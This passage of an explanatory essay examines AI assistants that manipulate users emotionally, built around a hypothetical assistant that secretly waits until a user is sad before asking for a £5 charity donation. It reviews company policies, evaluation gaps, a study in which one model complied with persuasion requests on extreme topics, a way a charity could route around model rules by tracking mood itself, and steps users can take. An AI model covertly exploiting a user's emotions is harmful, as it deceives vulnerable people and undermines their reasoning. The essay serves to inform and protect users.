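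These tests would miss the assistant in the example, because they didn't examine whether people were easier to influence when sad. Akbulut and colleagues suggest future work could study highly personalised, subliminal techniques that exploit vulnerable people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says the company will next study sound, video, images and AI systems that can act for themselves. Film and music are traditional ways to change a mood, so tests with sound and video would be closer to emotional priming.

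Google DeepMind's threshold covers only the harm that follows from manipulation, whereas its researchers Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because it undermines a person's reasoning even if she loses nothing. By their standard, the hidden timing would be wrong even for £5.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses. OpenAI went the other way in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

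In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model that secretly waited for a user to feel sad before asking for money would seem to violate the last three, even if it asked for only £5. As written, these values cover more cases than Google DeepMind's threshold does. But they describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and measuring how often the models comply would require a separate test.

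A charity could also get round such rules by using its own software to track the user's mood and choose the moment, then prompting the model for a short, honest appeal. The model would have no reason to refuse, because its instructions wouldn't mention sadness.

Company policies are an unreliable guide to how models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Yet Gemini's developer had a threshold for manipulation in its policy, and OpenAI had dropped its own. Even the models that refused might well write an appeal for a children's hospital, since that is not an extreme topic.

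### What users can do themselves

If neither the law nor the company stops a £5 request, the user must protect herself. She can't see why the assistant chose this moment, but she can notice that she is sad and ask where the feeling came from. In Schwarz and Clore's telephone study, mentioning the weather removed its apparent effect on people's life satisfaction. But the study was small and did not ask anyone for money, so nobody knows how much noticing the source of a feeling would protect a donor.

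Noticing the source of a feeling should help most with incidental emotions, which are unrelated to the decision. If a user realises that a film about a dog made her sad, she has a reason to disregard the sadness when she considers the hospital's request. Realising that a photograph of a sick child made her sad gives her no such reason, because the request is about the child.

Waiting is simpler, since it works even if she never identifies the source. In the experiments described earlier, the effect of anger was gone within about 10 minutes and the effect of a small free gift within about 20. Waiting until the next day would probably remove most of the influence of a passing mood.

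She would need to wait before making any promise. People tend to stand by decisions and opinions they formed in a mood even after it passes, so pledging while sad and paying a week later would offer little protection. The assistant could also ask again the next time she is sad. If she set her own rule, such as deciding about all donations on the first of the month, the assistant could no longer choose when she decides.

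Waiting weakens the effect of arguments less than the effect of emotions, which is partly an advantage. About 60% of the effect of the chatbot's hidden argument for social media remained after three weeks. A user who waits a day should therefore lose most of the effect of the sad film and keep most of what she learned about the hospital. However, she may forget to give, even if she would have been glad to.

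The evidence for labelling AI speakers is mixed. The AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and the Commission expects this to reduce the risk of deception. Disclosure eliminated the gain from AI-assisted letters in Niu and colleagues' fundraising experiment, but labels did not make AI-written messages less persuasive in another study. Open persuasion also worked on the voters in the eight-week chatbot experiment, even though they knew they were using an AI assistant.

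Warnings may be more useful when people think they are talking to a human. In the simulated romance scam, nearly all participants could tell which of their two partners was an AI once the researchers revealed that one of them was. But the researchers revealed this after the request to install an app, so the experiment can't show whether an earlier warning would have stopped anyone from agreeing.

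People do not always resist a tactic they recognise. When the companion chatbot appealed to fear of missing out, people noticed something manipulative but were no keener to stop using the app.

The user in the example would learn nothing from an AI label, because she already knows her assistant is a machine. A notice that the assistant had inferred her mood before asking for money would be more informative, and might prompt her to consider what caused the mood. Researchers could easily test this by showing the notice to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' donations.
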